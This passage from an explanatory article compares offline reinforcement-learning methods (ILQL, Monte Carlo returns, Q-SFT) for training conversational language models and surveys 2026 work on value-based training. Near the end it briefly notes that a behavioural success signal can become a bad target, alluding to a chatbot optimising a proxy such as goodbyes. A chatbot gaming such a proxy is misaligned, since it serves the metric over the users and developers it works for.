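The comparison did not include the Monte Carlo method, but Abdulhai and colleagues reported a score of −13.9 for it on the same twenty-questions task, between the scores for ILQL and Q-SFT. This suggests that backups can work in conversation if the model learns them in a suitable form, though scores from different papers are only roughly comparable.

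### Are backups worth the trouble?

The main objection to backups, which *Q-SFT* raises, is that their targets move. A Bellman target changes whenever the network learns, unlike a Monte Carlo target, which is a fixed number from the logs, and a long open-ended conversation gives errors many chances to build up. *Q-SFT* only partly solves this problem, because it changes the loss in which the moving target is used, but w still depends on the model's own estimates.

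*Q-SFT* supports this criticism by citing the two 2023 studies with small models as evidence that supervised methods often beat Q-learning on language tasks, but their results are more favourable to offline RL than that suggests. In *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation*, the best offline method beat plain fine-tuning on every dataset, by between one and five percentage points. In Abdulhai and colleagues' results, ILQL at least matched plain fine-tuning everywhere and lost to filtered fine-tuning only in car sales. The results do support the narrower criticism that ILQL's backups had no visible benefit in conversation over simply predicting the return.

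Size alone does not seem to make ILQL unstable, since Havrilla and colleagues used it to train a 20-billion-parameter model. But they rewarded single replies, so value estimates had to propagate back through only one reply. The model's best reward was −1.88, lower than the −1.77 reached by a 6.9-billion-parameter model from a different family.

The usual argument for backups is that other methods cannot stitch together good parts of different logged trajectories. *Q-SFT* cites a 2022 analysis by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, which showed that methods like the decision transformer can't do this in general. Stitching can matter a lot, as in the maze results, where ILQL came close to a perfect score and the Monte Carlo method was well behind.

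*On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation* questions whether the defence applies to text. It suggests that written replies form a tree, in which two different beginnings never lead to the same point. There would then be nothing to stitch, and a decision transformer should do about as well as ILQL. Full conversation histories do form such a tree, but a network can still treat two different histories as similar. Bortkiewicz and colleagues found that this kind of generalisation sometimes let Monte Carlo methods stitch too, so backups may not be necessary even where stitching helps.

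An experiment could settle much of this by training both methods, with equal tuning, on the same conversations between people, leaving out certain combinations of good openings and good endings. If ILQL found those combinations and the Monte Carlo method did not, that would justify ILQL's extra complexity. Until then, the Monte Carlo method is a sensible first choice for conversation logs, because it is simpler and did better in all three conversations where researchers compared the two.

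### Value-based training in 2026

Researchers still use both ILQL and Monte Carlo returns, which *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* describes as the two popular methods. The paper's formulas for choosing actions use only the learned values, not the supervised model's probabilities. With this setting, ILQL did well in the picture game but lost every game of Wordle.

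*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026) adapts ILQL to agents that carry out multi-step tasks. It estimates one Q and one V for each whole utterance from the model's internal state at the last token, so a reward has to travel back through perhaps ten utterances instead of several hundred tokens. It also trains on separate steps instead of full histories. The researchers first train agents by imitation, then use the additional data those agents collect for the offline stage. Finally, they train the policy to give higher probability to utterances with higher estimated values.

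*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (September 2026) uses a value function that predicts several observed user behaviours separately instead of one total reward. A shop, for example, might predict whether a customer will answer, repeat her question or ask for a manager. These predictions give the model something to learn from in every conversation, even when the final outcome is rare or arrives late. They could also help a developer see why the agent prefers a reply, which is hard to tell from a single number. But someone still has to decide how much each behaviour matters, and a sign of success can easily become a bad target, as Meta's experience with goodbyes shows.

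These papers show that researchers are still interested in value-based training on stored data, but they don't show how many businesses use it to train customer-facing chatbots.
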